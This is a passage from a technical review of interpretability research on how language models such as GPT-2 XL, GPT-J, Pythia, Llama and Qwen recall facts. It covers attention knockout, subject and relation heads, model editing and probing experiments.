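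| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The main paths end early, which agrees with causal tracing results. *Moir* (2026) traced Llama 3.1 8B and found the largest effect at layer 4. Most paths contain several layers, which fits the results from Pythia. The evidence for skipping layers is much stronger in Qwen, where 78.6% of main paths leave out at least one layer, than in Llama, where 33.1% do. A typical Llama path uses nearly every layer up to its end point.

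Hochman and colleagues found an alternative path for 80.1% of Llama's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. For about a third of prompts in each model, they could also join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative, and the model still answered correctly. These results show that later layers can load the fact when an intervention forces them to, but not that the model uses those layers in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues say the alternatives may be useless remnants of training. The depth of the alternatives also depends on the test. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of Gates's, the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later, while the main paths barely changed.

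The finished vectors at the subject are necessary but often not sufficient. Replacing them with Gates's vectors from the end point onward made the model lose the answer in more than 99% of cases on the main paths. But when Hochman and colleagues kept only the finished vectors and used Gates's in all earlier layers, Llama gave the right answer in 56% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the other cases, the models also needed information from the subject's earlier vectors.

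Further tests showed that some of this information can move to later tokens before the model finishes loading the fact onto the subject. At least one layer on the main path had to pass information onward in 50.1% of Llama's cases and 63.8% of Qwen's. In about 15% of all paths, this had to happen as early as layer 0.

The models may not need to form a complete representation of the name either. For subjects with several tokens, the team took the vector at the last token after each layer on the path and inserted it into a separate prompt designed to make the model write out the name. This recovered the full name from at least one vector on the main path for only 12.9% of Llama's subjects and 9.1% of Qwen's. This is weak evidence against the joining step found in Pythia, because a vector could identify Angela Merkel even if the model can't write out her name from it.

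Two features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to "Paris is the capital of". First, each step on a path is a whole layer, so the method doesn't separate the MLP from attention. Second, most of the prompts put the relation before the subject, as in the Merkel example, so the vectors at "Merkel" can include information from "mother tongue". The vectors at "Paris" can't include information from "capital", because it comes later in the prompt. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but they tested few prompts with the subject first.

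### Why editing works in so many layers

Hochman and colleagues suggest that their paths could explain why the best layer to edit need not be the one with the largest tracing effect. If a fact depends on several successive changes to the subject's vector, an edit could succeed by altering any necessary change, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They did not edit any facts to test this.

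Their proposal is less able to explain edits in late layers. In GPT-J, ROME scored above 96% at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, including layers 21 and 25 of 28. If the subject is ready as early in GPT-J as in Llama and Qwen, these edits come long after the necessary changes. The late edits fit better with the idea that an edit overrides existing information, since a strong enough signal for the new answer could replace the old one at any layer that later attention heads still read. They could also work through a normally inactive route.

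Researchers could compare the explanations by finding the path for a fact and then editing that fact in layers on and off the path. If Hochman and colleagues are right, edits in early layers on the path should work better than edits in early layers the path skips. Qwen would be the better model for this test, because few of Llama's paths skip any layers.

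## Three steps from subject to answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In "Beats Music is owned by", the model collects facts about the company at "Music" but has to predict "Apple" at "by". Geva and colleagues studied how the answer gets from one position to the other in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and they propose three steps. Early MLP layers add the subject's attributes to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that matches the relation.

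The experiments used only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of facts built by Meng and colleagues. The answer was the first token the model predicted, even if that was only part of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Every word outside the subject's name counted as part of the relation.

### Blocking the subject and the relation

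Attention knockout uses the same term as the causal mask, a number M added to each attention score:

score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d + M(i, j)

M is normally 0 for positions the head can read. Knockout sets it to −∞ for a chosen pair, in every head of a layer:

M("by", "Music") = −∞ for every head

Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, then moved this window through the model. They measured the relative change in the answer's probability:

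change = (P(Apple, with blocking) − P(Apple)) / P(Apple)

These changes are relative, so a fall in probability from 50% to 20% is a change of −60%. Blocking the subject reduced the probability by up to about 60% on average, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the peak in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

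Most of the subject's information came from the last token of its name. Blocking the last position from reading that token typically cut the answer's probability by 50% to 100%, while blocking only the rest of the name usually didn't reduce it. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation in any single layer made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the last position gathers the relation over several layers.

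### What the subject's vector contains

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They compared these with words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, after removing common words and very short tokens. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 that appear in those paragraphs:

attributes rate = matching tokens / 50

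For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". On average, the rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. The measure is loose, because a word can appear in a paragraph about someone without being a fact about them. The top tokens can also be wrong. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they include both "Jakarta" and "Bangkok".

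Some of these associations exist before the first layer. In GPT-2 XL, the starting vector of the highest-scoring token in each name had an average attributes rate of 19.3%, but the average of all the name's starting vectors had a rate of only 4.1%. The layers add the rest. When Geva and colleagues set the MLP updates at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive early layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention updates instead reduced it by less than 30%.

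Individual parts of the MLP updates are sometimes readable too. For "Beats Music", one of the largest contributions in layer 20 promotes "Technology", "Apple" and "iPod". Geva and colleagues found such examples by inspection and didn't measure how common they are.

### From many attributes to one answer

A subject's vector can contain hundreds of associations, from which the model must select one. Geva and colleagues looked for this selection in the updates that each layer adds at the last position. They converted each update into a ranking of tokens and recorded an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's final answer. The table gives the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

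| Update at the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all other words blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, only the last subject token and last position readable | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Attention, only the first token readable | 0% | 0% |
| MLP | 31.3% | 41.0% |

In GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the answer more than twice as often as MLP layers did. These extractions occurred mainly in the layers where blocking the subject had hurt predictions most. Blocking either the subject or the other words prevented many extractions, which is consistent with attention needing both.

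The heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. Just before an extraction event, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. After attention read that vector, the answer ranked first. A few ranks far down the list can distort the average, so it may not describe a typical prompt.

Extraction also depends on enrichment. Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, which lacked what the MLP layers in between add. The extraction rate fell by up to half. Using early vectors for the other words had less effect, so those vectors seem to be ready much earlier.

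In nearly a third of GPT-2 XL's prompts, no attention update ranked the answer first, so these prompts had no extraction event. Several layers may each have contributed a little, which this all-or-nothing measure would miss. An extraction event shows that a layer's output points to the answer, but not that the model would have failed without that output.

### Answers in a head's own weights

An attention head could find "Apple" in the vector at "Music", or its own weights could turn a related product or company into "Apple". To look for the second possibility, Geva and colleagues passed each token's starting vector, eₜ, through a head's OV circuit and compared the result with the starting vectors of all tokens, E:

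scores for token t = E O V eₜ

A head counted as containing the mapping from subject to answer if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for any part of the subject's name. Such a head existed for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their strongest mappings covered hundreds of associations.

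Head 3 of layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple". Another head maps "Korea" to "Seoul" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo", but also "Vietnamese" to "Thai". These mappings support the idea that factual associations exist in attention weights as well as in MLP layers.

The test is approximate because it uses a token's starting vector, while a head in layer 37 receives a vector that about 36 layers have already changed. The head's OV circuit may act quite differently on that vector. The test can also miss mappings that work only on an enriched vector.

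Some of the mappings are closer to educated guesses than to facts about a particular subject. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, the head produces "Amsterdam" from the token "van". One of the seven busiest heads maps "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Germany". Such a head would often be right about people and places for which it stores no specific information, so accuracy alone can't distinguish these guesses from recall.

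### The same fact in two word orders

Applied to "Paris is the capital of", the account works as follows:

1. At "Paris", early MLP layers add attributes such as "France" and "Seine", whatever the relation turns out to be.
2. At "of", attention in the lower layers collects the information that the sentence asks for the country of a capital.
3. In the upper layers, heads at "of" read "Paris" and write "France".

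In the last step, the query at "of" can change only how much weight a head gives to "Paris", not what the head's OV circuit writes from that position. So for the model to favour "France" over "Seine", either the query has to make the right heads attend to "Paris", or later layers have to select from what the heads write. But Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads in Pythia extract a subject's attributes whatever the relation.

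The prompt "The capital of France is" puts the relation before the subject. The vector at "France" can therefore take in "capital", so the model could compute "Paris" there and copy it to the last position. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by word order and found that information from the subject reached the last position in the same layers for both orders. When the relation came first, blocking information from it hurt predictions more, and did so across more layers. They attribute this to the unusual effects of the first token.

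*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested more directly whether the relation and the subject stay separate, using four newer models and eight kinds of prompt, from capitals to past tenses. In one test, Agarwal copied the vector at the last position of a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. The model should output "Japanese" if the vector carried a finished answer, or "French" if it carried only the relation, which the model would then apply to France.

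In the middle layers, the models mostly applied the new relation to the original subject. At the best layer for each model, this happened in 79% to 86% of cases, and the model copied the other prompt's answer in at most 11%. This is good evidence that the vector at "France" holds more than the capital, even when the word "capital" comes earlier in the prompt, since the model could still get "French" from it.

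Agarwal also measured the layer at which each kind of information at the last position began to control the answer. The table gives the first layer where copying the last position's vector changed the answer as expected in more than 40% of cases, both at that layer and at the next one tested.

| Model | Total layers | Relation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
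| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% shrinks the gap from 12 layers to 4 in Llama-3.2-3B, but the relation still comes first in every model. Information about the subject is present at the subject's own position before it reaches the last position. Copying the vector at the subject, for example from "Japan" to "France", changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers. It rarely did so in the late layers, after the information had moved to the last position.

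GPT-2 Small may divide the work between attention and MLP layers differently. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) used prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two heads, 9.8 and 10.0 (layer.head), mainly attend to "France" and copy the country's name to the last position. The logit lens shows "France" becoming prominent there at layer 9 and "Paris" overtaking it at layer 10. Lv and colleagues conclude that a late MLP layer turns the country into its capital, so attention here largely moves the question's subject instead of its answer.

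Head 9.8 also does part of the conversion. Like the mappings in GPT-2 XL, its OV circuit ranks some correct capitals among the top tokens even when it receives only a country's starting vector. The main tests covered only 15 countries, in a much smaller model than Geva and colleagues used. These tests can't show whether the MLP's larger role comes from the word order, the type of fact or the size of the model.

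Two other knockout studies found a less orderly sequence. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) marked by hand the words that express the relation, instead of counting everything outside the subject. It reports that the subject and the relation both mattered most in layers 10 to 20, in English and other languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found that in three multilingual models, words outside the subject stayed important in later layers or had a second peak there. The steps may therefore overlap, even if the relation starts to arrive first.

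### When the subject is the first token

In "Paris is the capital of", the subject is in the first position, which often acts as an attention sink, where heads put attention they don't need elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 Small, tokens in the second half of 40-token texts gave an average of 56% of their attention to the first position. This sink depended on the position rather than the word. Setting the first word's own vector to zero left the average almost unchanged, but giving the first position the second's position vector reduced it to 2%.

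Blocking a subject at the start of a prompt also removes the sink, which complicates the knockout results. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first token often hurt the prediction, whatever the token was. When they repeated the experiment without blocking the first token, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The separate peaks for the relation and the subject remained, so the order of the steps is better supported than the size of the effects.

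A more serious problem is that the vector at the first position may stop identifying its word. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) compared the expanded vectors inside GPT-2 XL's MLP layers. Up to about layer 8, the vectors for different first tokens varied as much as those for later tokens. By layer 17, the first-token vectors were on average only 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. GPT-J showed the same pattern. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) found that without a start marker, the first vector in Llama-3.1-8B points in nearly the same direction within two layers, whatever the word.

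Editing experiments show that it matters for facts whether the subject is the first token. *KnowledgeDebugger* used the editing method ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer to "The capital of Germany is" without side effects. A similar edit to "China is located on the continent of", where the subject is also a single token but comes first, broke the model. The edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by a factor of 50.

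Yang and colleagues traced this damage to an inconsistency in ROME's code, which mixed vectors for the subject at the start of a text with vectors for the subject after other words. They fixed it by using only vectors for the subject after other words. The edits then stopped breaking the model, but in GPT-2 XL only 5% of them changed the answer when the subject began the prompt. Putting random text in front of the same prompts raised this to 100% in GPT-2 XL, and from 31% to 100% in GPT-J.

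So the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL process "Paris" differently at the start of a text than later on. If the model still answers "France", it may rely on attributes added in the first few layers, copy the city's identity to a later word before the vectors become alike, or use the small differences that remain. Yang and colleagues didn't test these possibilities. The problem is smaller for longer names, whose last token isn't the first in the text, and putting a few words before the subject avoids it altogether.

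### Information that goes around the block

Information about Beats Music could also reach "by" through "owned", since the knockout doesn't block that route. Hochman and colleagues found that subject information moves early, which gives some reason to think this happens.

Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to reduce such leaks. They also argue that a connection is important if removing it hurts the prediction, even if other routes exist. This argument supports their interpretation of large effects but not of small ones. If blocking the relation in upper layers does little, the model may have finished using it or may already have copied it elsewhere. Leaks could also help explain why attention still extracted the answer in about 30% of GPT-2 XL's prompts with the subject blocked, though some of those answers may never have depended on the subject.

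### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Geva and colleagues kept only correct answers, but a model can be right without recalling a fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM to separate such cases. It sorts prompts into four groups:

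- Exact recall: the answer is correct, the subject is well known, and no obvious shortcut leads to the answer. It also has to appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question.
- Shortcut: the model gives a consistent answer about an invented person, place or organisation, and a cue in the name or wording can explain it.
- Guess: the model gives an answer of the right type about an obscure subject, but only for one wording.
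- Ordinary text: the next word isn't a fact, as in a sentence from the middle of a biography.

Saynova and colleagues then repeated the knockout experiment in GPT-2 XL. The table gives the approximate drop in the predicted word's probability at the most important layers.

| Group | Example | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of (Singapore) | 80% | 15% |
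| Shortcut | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of (Japan) | Little or none | 20% |
| Guess | Sonar Kollektiv originated in (Russia) | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Nara also enjoyed success in the (singles) | 7% | 50% |

Exact recall depends even more on the subject than Geva and colleagues found, and attention extracts the answer more often. Exact recall was also the only group in which causal tracing clearly identified the middle MLP layers at the subject. These results support enrichment and extraction as an account of recall. The evidence for a separate step that brings in the relation is weaker, because blocking the other words did much less damage than the 35% to 45% in the original study.

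Word order may explain some of that difference, because nearly all the PRISM prompts begin with the subject, while CounterFact mixes both orders. It can't explain why guesses depend so much more on the other words, since guesses and exact recall use the same sentence templates. The attention sink can't fully explain the 80% either, because the ordinary sentences also begin with their subject, and blocking it there caused only a 7% drop.

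When the model uses a shortcut, the answer seems to come mainly from late MLP layers at the last position rather than from attention. Blocking the subject even raised the answer's probability when the cue was in the wording. When the cue was in a person's name, blocking the subject lowered the probability only slightly. This is puzzling because the name has to reach the last position somehow, and Saynova and colleagues do not explain it.

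They also checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. In 510 of them, a shortcut could explain the answer. For example, the model completes "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple", but it also assigns a high probability to "Apple" when "It" replaces the product's name. About 478 prompts had a well-known subject and no detected shortcut. Some of these answers could still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact and so can't show whether the model answers consistently. The original averages therefore probably combine several ways of reaching an answer.

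Sorting the prompts this way has limits. A detected cue shows that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it, and the filters miss some cues. Given invented names, GPT-2 XL made 1,771 consistent predictions for which the filters found no cue, and 938 of these named a country for an invented capital. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the model infers the country from how the city's name looks. A correct country after "is the capital of" may therefore also be inferred from the name, especially if the city is obscure.

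## How separate heads add up to one answer in Pythia

A whole attention layer can point to the right answer even if none of its heads does so alone. Geva and colleagues measured whole layers when they proposed that attention extracts the attribute matching the relation. Chughtai and colleagues studied individual heads in Pythia-2.8b, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads promoted facts about the Colosseum, including "Rome" as well as "Italy", and others promoted countries in general. "Italy" scored highest because both groups promoted it.

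The researchers wrote 106 prompts by hand for ten relations and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. For each prompt, they also listed wrong answers that were either other attributes of the subject or other answers that fit the relation. For the prompt about the Colosseum's country, the first kind includes "Rome" and "ruins", and the second includes "Albania" and "Egypt". Both kinds rank high in the model's output. For the Colosseum, "Italy" comes first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. This order suggests that the model combines separate evidence about the subject and the relation, but it doesn't show which components supply that evidence.

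### Splitting a head's output by source token

Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution, but split each head's contribution by source token. For a head working at the last position i, token j contributes this much to the logit of "Italy":

contribution(j) = weight(i, j) × (O V xⱼ) · u

Here u is the unembedding vector for "Italy", and the formula leaves out the rescaling steps. Adding the contributions from "The Colosseum" gives the head's subject share, and adding those from "is in the country of" gives its relation share. Chughtai and colleagues averaged these shares over all prompts with the same relation and sorted the heads by their ratio:

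- In a subject head, the subject share is more than ten times the relation share.
- In a relation head, the relation share is more than ten times the subject share.
- All other heads are mixed.

Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed. The cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Head 26.8 (layer.head) counts as mixed, but on the Eiffel Tower prompt it behaves like a subject head, adding 1.82 to the logit of "France" through the subject and 0.09 through the relation, a ratio of about 21. On the Colosseum prompt, it adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" through the subject and 0.11 through the relation, a ratio of about 9.

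### "Basketball" in answer to a question about countries

Head 22.17 is a subject head that promotes "basketball" when it attends to a basketball player's name. Its attention to "Michael Jordan" stays high regardless of which fact about him would complete the prompt, so it promotes "basketball" even on "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of". It attends less to the names of players of other sports. For Roger Federer, the words it promotes most include "court" and "serve" but not "tennis".

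Head 17.2 is more general. It promotes "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "England" and "London" for Stephen Hawking. Unlike head 22.17, it attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city.

Chughtai and colleagues found these words by passing the subject's vector through each head's OV circuit and then the unembedding matrix. This shows what the head would write if it attended only to the subject.

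### Countries whatever the subject

Relation heads attend to words such as "country" and promote many possible answers. For the prompt "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head promotes "territory" and "country" most strongly, then a mixture of place words and country names, with England and the Netherlands ranked above France. For a given relation, these heads promote mostly the same words for every subject.

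One relation head, 13.31, matters for both countries and sports. It seems to specialise in places, and Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it promotes "basketball" because the word can begin a place name such as "basketball stadium".

To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest ones between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. On average, performance didn't fall on the sports prompts, and the right answer's probability didn't fall on the country prompts. But on the country prompts, the right answer's lead over the other prompt's answer shrank slightly, so those heads may carry a little information about the subject.

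The MLP layers at the last position also promote answers that fit the relation without favouring the right one. For the Eiffel Tower, their combined output ranks the beginnings of "Niger" and "Burkina Faso" highest, and "France" isn't in the top 50. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that these layers use the output of relation heads or read information about the relation directly. They don't explain why the layers' behaviour also depends on the subject for some relations.

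### How the contributions add up

Suppose that the heads contribute the following logits on "Fact: Paris is the capital of". The numbers are invented.

| | France | Seine | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neither group can find the answer alone. The subject heads leave "France" tied with "Seine", and the relation heads leave it tied with "Germany". Together they give "France" a probability of about 84% among the three words:

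e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e²) = 148.4 / 175.9 ≈ 0.84

An MLP contribution of 1 to every country would raise this to about 91%. It would widen the lead of "France" over "Seine" but not over "Germany".

Chughtai and colleagues compare this summing to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could give one point for divisibility by 2, another for divisibility by 3, and then subtract 1.5, so that only numbers divisible by both end up above zero. They speculate that models use such sums because several shallow calculations are easier to learn than one long chain. Small contributions to wrong answers also do little harm after the softmax, as long as the right answer has a clear lead.

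In the additive account of factual recall, several components support the right answer, differ in which wrong answers they also support, and work better together than separately. Addition alone would be a trivial finding, because every transformer's logits are a sum of contributions. In Pythia-2.8b, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered that logit.

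They also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits without changing what later components received, so other heads could not compensate. The table shows how much this increased the loss, the negative log of the right answer's probability, for four relations.

| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
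| Country of a landmark | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Sport of a player | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Capital of a country | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Main nutrient of a food | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

A loss of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 60%. Without the relation heads, the loss for landmarks rises to about 4.1, or a probability of less than 2%. How much each type of head matters varies considerably between relations. Subject heads matter little for sports, probably because mixed heads also read the player's name. Seven of the ten strongest heads for that relation are mixed.

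### Does the relation select the attribute?

On another view, the relation forms a query that picks one attribute out of the subject's vector. The query would make the heads that extract countries read more from "Paris" and the heads that extract rivers read less. In the invented example, the subject heads would then add 3 to "France" and almost nothing to "Seine".

The two views predict different results when the relation changes but the subject stays the same. If the prompt is about which river runs through Paris, pure addition predicts that the subject heads will still add 3 to "France", while selection predicts that they will add less. Head 22.17 fits addition, since it promotes "basketball" whatever the question. Head 17.2 fits selection, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads like it, all for attributes related to countries. The attention of some other subject heads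 also varied with the relation, but in ways the researchers mostly couldn't interpret.

More recent evidence suggests that selection plays a larger role. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a date. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject. The paper then removed what the most relation-sensitive heads read from the subject, did the same for a matched set of random heads as a comparison, and concluded that the relation-sensitive heads help cause the right prediction.

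Other results fit both views. A whole attention layer can rank "France" first because one head selected it or because several heads each raised its score. Agarwal changed which relation a model applied by replacing the vector at the last position, but that vector affects both the heads' queries and the MLP layers.

The two processes can also occur together. Head 23.22, a mixed head, separately adds 0.96 to "Italy" through "The Colosseum" and 0.30 through the relation words. The relation words also favour "Italy" over other countries. The word "country" alone wouldn't cause this, so earlier heads must have copied information about the Colosseum onto the relation words.

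Chughtai and colleagues tested this by blocking every relation word except the last from attending to the subject. "Italy" then fell from first to sixteenth place in the part of head 23.22's output that came from the relation words. They repeated the test on six mixed heads with three prompts each. The correct answer's rank got worse in 11 of the 18 cases, improved in three and stayed the same in four.

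In the larger Pythia-6.9b, this leak makes even a relation head depend on the subject. Head 26.6 attends only to the relation words, yet it promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the relation words were blocked from attending to the player's name, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Splitting a head's contribution by source token therefore can't show where the information originated. An earlier head at the "sport" token could even have used its query to select the player's sport, before any contributions were added up at the last position.

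### The same division of labour in GPT-2 XL

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) examined 25 upper-layer heads in GPT-2 XL. They trained a second language model to write sentences that would make a given head produce nearly the same output, then checked the sentences by running them through GPT-2 XL. The output carries the information that the matching sentences share. For one head, the matching sentences were about different products but all contained "developed by". For another, they all mentioned Czech names or places.

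Six of the 25 heads almost always carried only the relation, and five carried only the subject. The other 14 varied between prompts and sometimes carried both. This division resembles the one in Pythia. The method doesn't depend on converting outputs into logits.

The heads that read the subject usually carried its most prominent attribute, even if the prompt asked for something else. On a prompt about who owned a product, one head carried only the subject's connection to audio. On a prompt about a soccer player, another head carried the right answer, "soccer", but its output was nearly the same for a sentence about the language a player spoke. Different heads could also extract different attributes of one subject. For the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried his profession and another carried his nationality or language.

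In one case, the method revealed a mistake in the model's knowledge. A head gave similar outputs for "U of York" and "York University", which is in Canada, but not for "University of York", which is in England. GPT-2 XL seems to place "U of York" in Canada, since "Toronto" is among its top continuations of "U of York is located in".

Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the relation determined which attribute these heads extracted, but they looked at only 25 heads and say that others may use the relation as a query. They also suggest that addition across heads could explain why Geva and colleagues found the right answer ranked first in the output of whole attention layers.

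The method could also miss selection in the heads studied, because it compares the directions of their outputs and ignores their size. If a query made a head read less from the subject, the head's output could shrink while keeping almost the same direction. So the results are good evidence that active heads often carry attributes irrelevant to the query, but weaker evidence that the relation doesn't affect how strongly the heads write those attributes.

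### A head for countries and a layer that lowers the answer

In GPT-2 Small, Lv and colleagues also tested the country-copying heads 9.8 and 10.0 on prompts about who developed a product. Only head 10.0 remained active. It is also one of the name movers, so it seems to be a general copying head.

Head 9.8 could be specific to questions about countries or simply to country names. The product prompts contain no country, so the head may have had nothing to read. A prompt that names a country but requires something other than its capital would better test whether the relation controls this head. Lv and colleagues tried to trace what directs the two heads to the country, but found the influence spread over many earlier heads, each with a small effect.

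Their analysis of the next step also partly resembles the results from Pythia. They approximated the output of the MLP in layer 10 as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector. That vector points from countries towards their capitals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.946, and Lv and colleagues compare its effect to applying a function, "get capital". But because the vector is the same for every prompt, it can only favour capitals as a group over countries. The information needed to pick Paris rather than Rome has to come from elsewhere, perhaps head 9.8, which already promotes some correct capitals.

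The last layer of GPT-2 Small then makes the right answer less likely. Most of its heads attend to the first token, and some push the prediction towards common tokens such as "the" and "and", so attention to the first token can affect the prediction. The MLP layer pushes the prediction towards an average of all words, weighted by how common they are. When Lv and colleagues stopped the heads from reading earlier tokens and subtracted the MLP layer's constant vector, the right capital's probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They suggest that making the model less confident avoids large training losses when its answer is wrong.

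They found similar damping in other models, though in Llama-2-7B the last layer's heads support the answer and only the MLP layer lowers it.

### Reading the relation from the heads' outputs

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested how well the heads' outputs reveal which relation a text expresses. They used four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each test, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted numbers from inside the model. They trained it on five examples of each of five relations and tested it on new examples, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

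| What the probe received | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's whole contribution | 89.7–91.1% |
| The full vector at the same stage, not split by head | 75.1–86.8% |
| Each head's contribution through the last subject token | 64.6–65.3% |
| The subject token's contribution, summed over heads | 59.6–60.2% |

The gap between about 90% and about 65% suggests that the heads get much of their information about the relation from words other than the subject, which is consistent with the relation heads in Pythia. The subject token's contribution still does far better than guessing, which might seem to show that the relation affects how heads read the subject.

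One simpler explanation is that the kind of subject narrows down the relation, because a text about a star is more likely to give its constellation than its spouse. Another is that the prompts showed the model the whole text with both names blanked out before it filled them in. The model had therefore already read the words for the relation when it reached the subject's name, so the subject's vector could contain information about the relation.

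The labelled subject also isn't always the name the probe relies on most. In a text about a sea serpent from Norse mythology, the label was "World Serpent", but the probe got most of its evidence from the serpent's other name, "Jörmungandr". Popovič and Färber think such mismatches probably help explain the lower scores.

The results also depend on how the researchers train the probe. With only one example of each relation, probes on the separate heads were right 38% to 43% of the time, compared with 59% to 66% for probes on the full vector. The model's internal values were as informative as before, but the probe had less data to learn from.

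Like the logit lens, a probe shows what information is readable, not whether the model uses it, because the probe has its own weights. Suppose a head writes the relation along a direction that no later component responds to. A probe could learn that direction and classify relations almost perfectly, yet removing that direction would leave the model's answer unchanged. Popovič and Färber say that their scores for heads and words explain the probe's decisions, not the model's computation. Testing the model itself would take an intervention like the one Yao and colleagues made on the singular-or-plural signal in Pythia-1b.

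A probe can also miss information that the model uses. When Popovič and Färber increased the number of relations to 16, Llama-3.1-8B's score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for a star's constellation but 41% to 48% for mother, child and spouse. This may be because the model represents several relations between the same two people along overlapping directions, which would make them hard for a linear probe to separate even if the model could still give the right name.

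## False prompts and unknown subjects

Most experiments on factual recall use only prompts that the model completes correctly. A prompt can contradict what the model learned in training, as in "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". Heads could then copy "London" from the first sentence or extract "Warsaw" from the vector at "Poland". A prompt can also name a subject that the model learned nothing about, so the heads have no fact to carry.

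### How often models follow a false prompt

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 and Pythia models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" They paired every country with every other country's capital, which made 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and with the real capital 43% of the time.

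Larger models gave the real capital more often, as did models asked about countries that appear often in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents on which Pythia was trained. Models were less likely to repeat a false answer when it was a common city such as Beijing than when it was a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, perhaps because they already link Beijing firmly to China.

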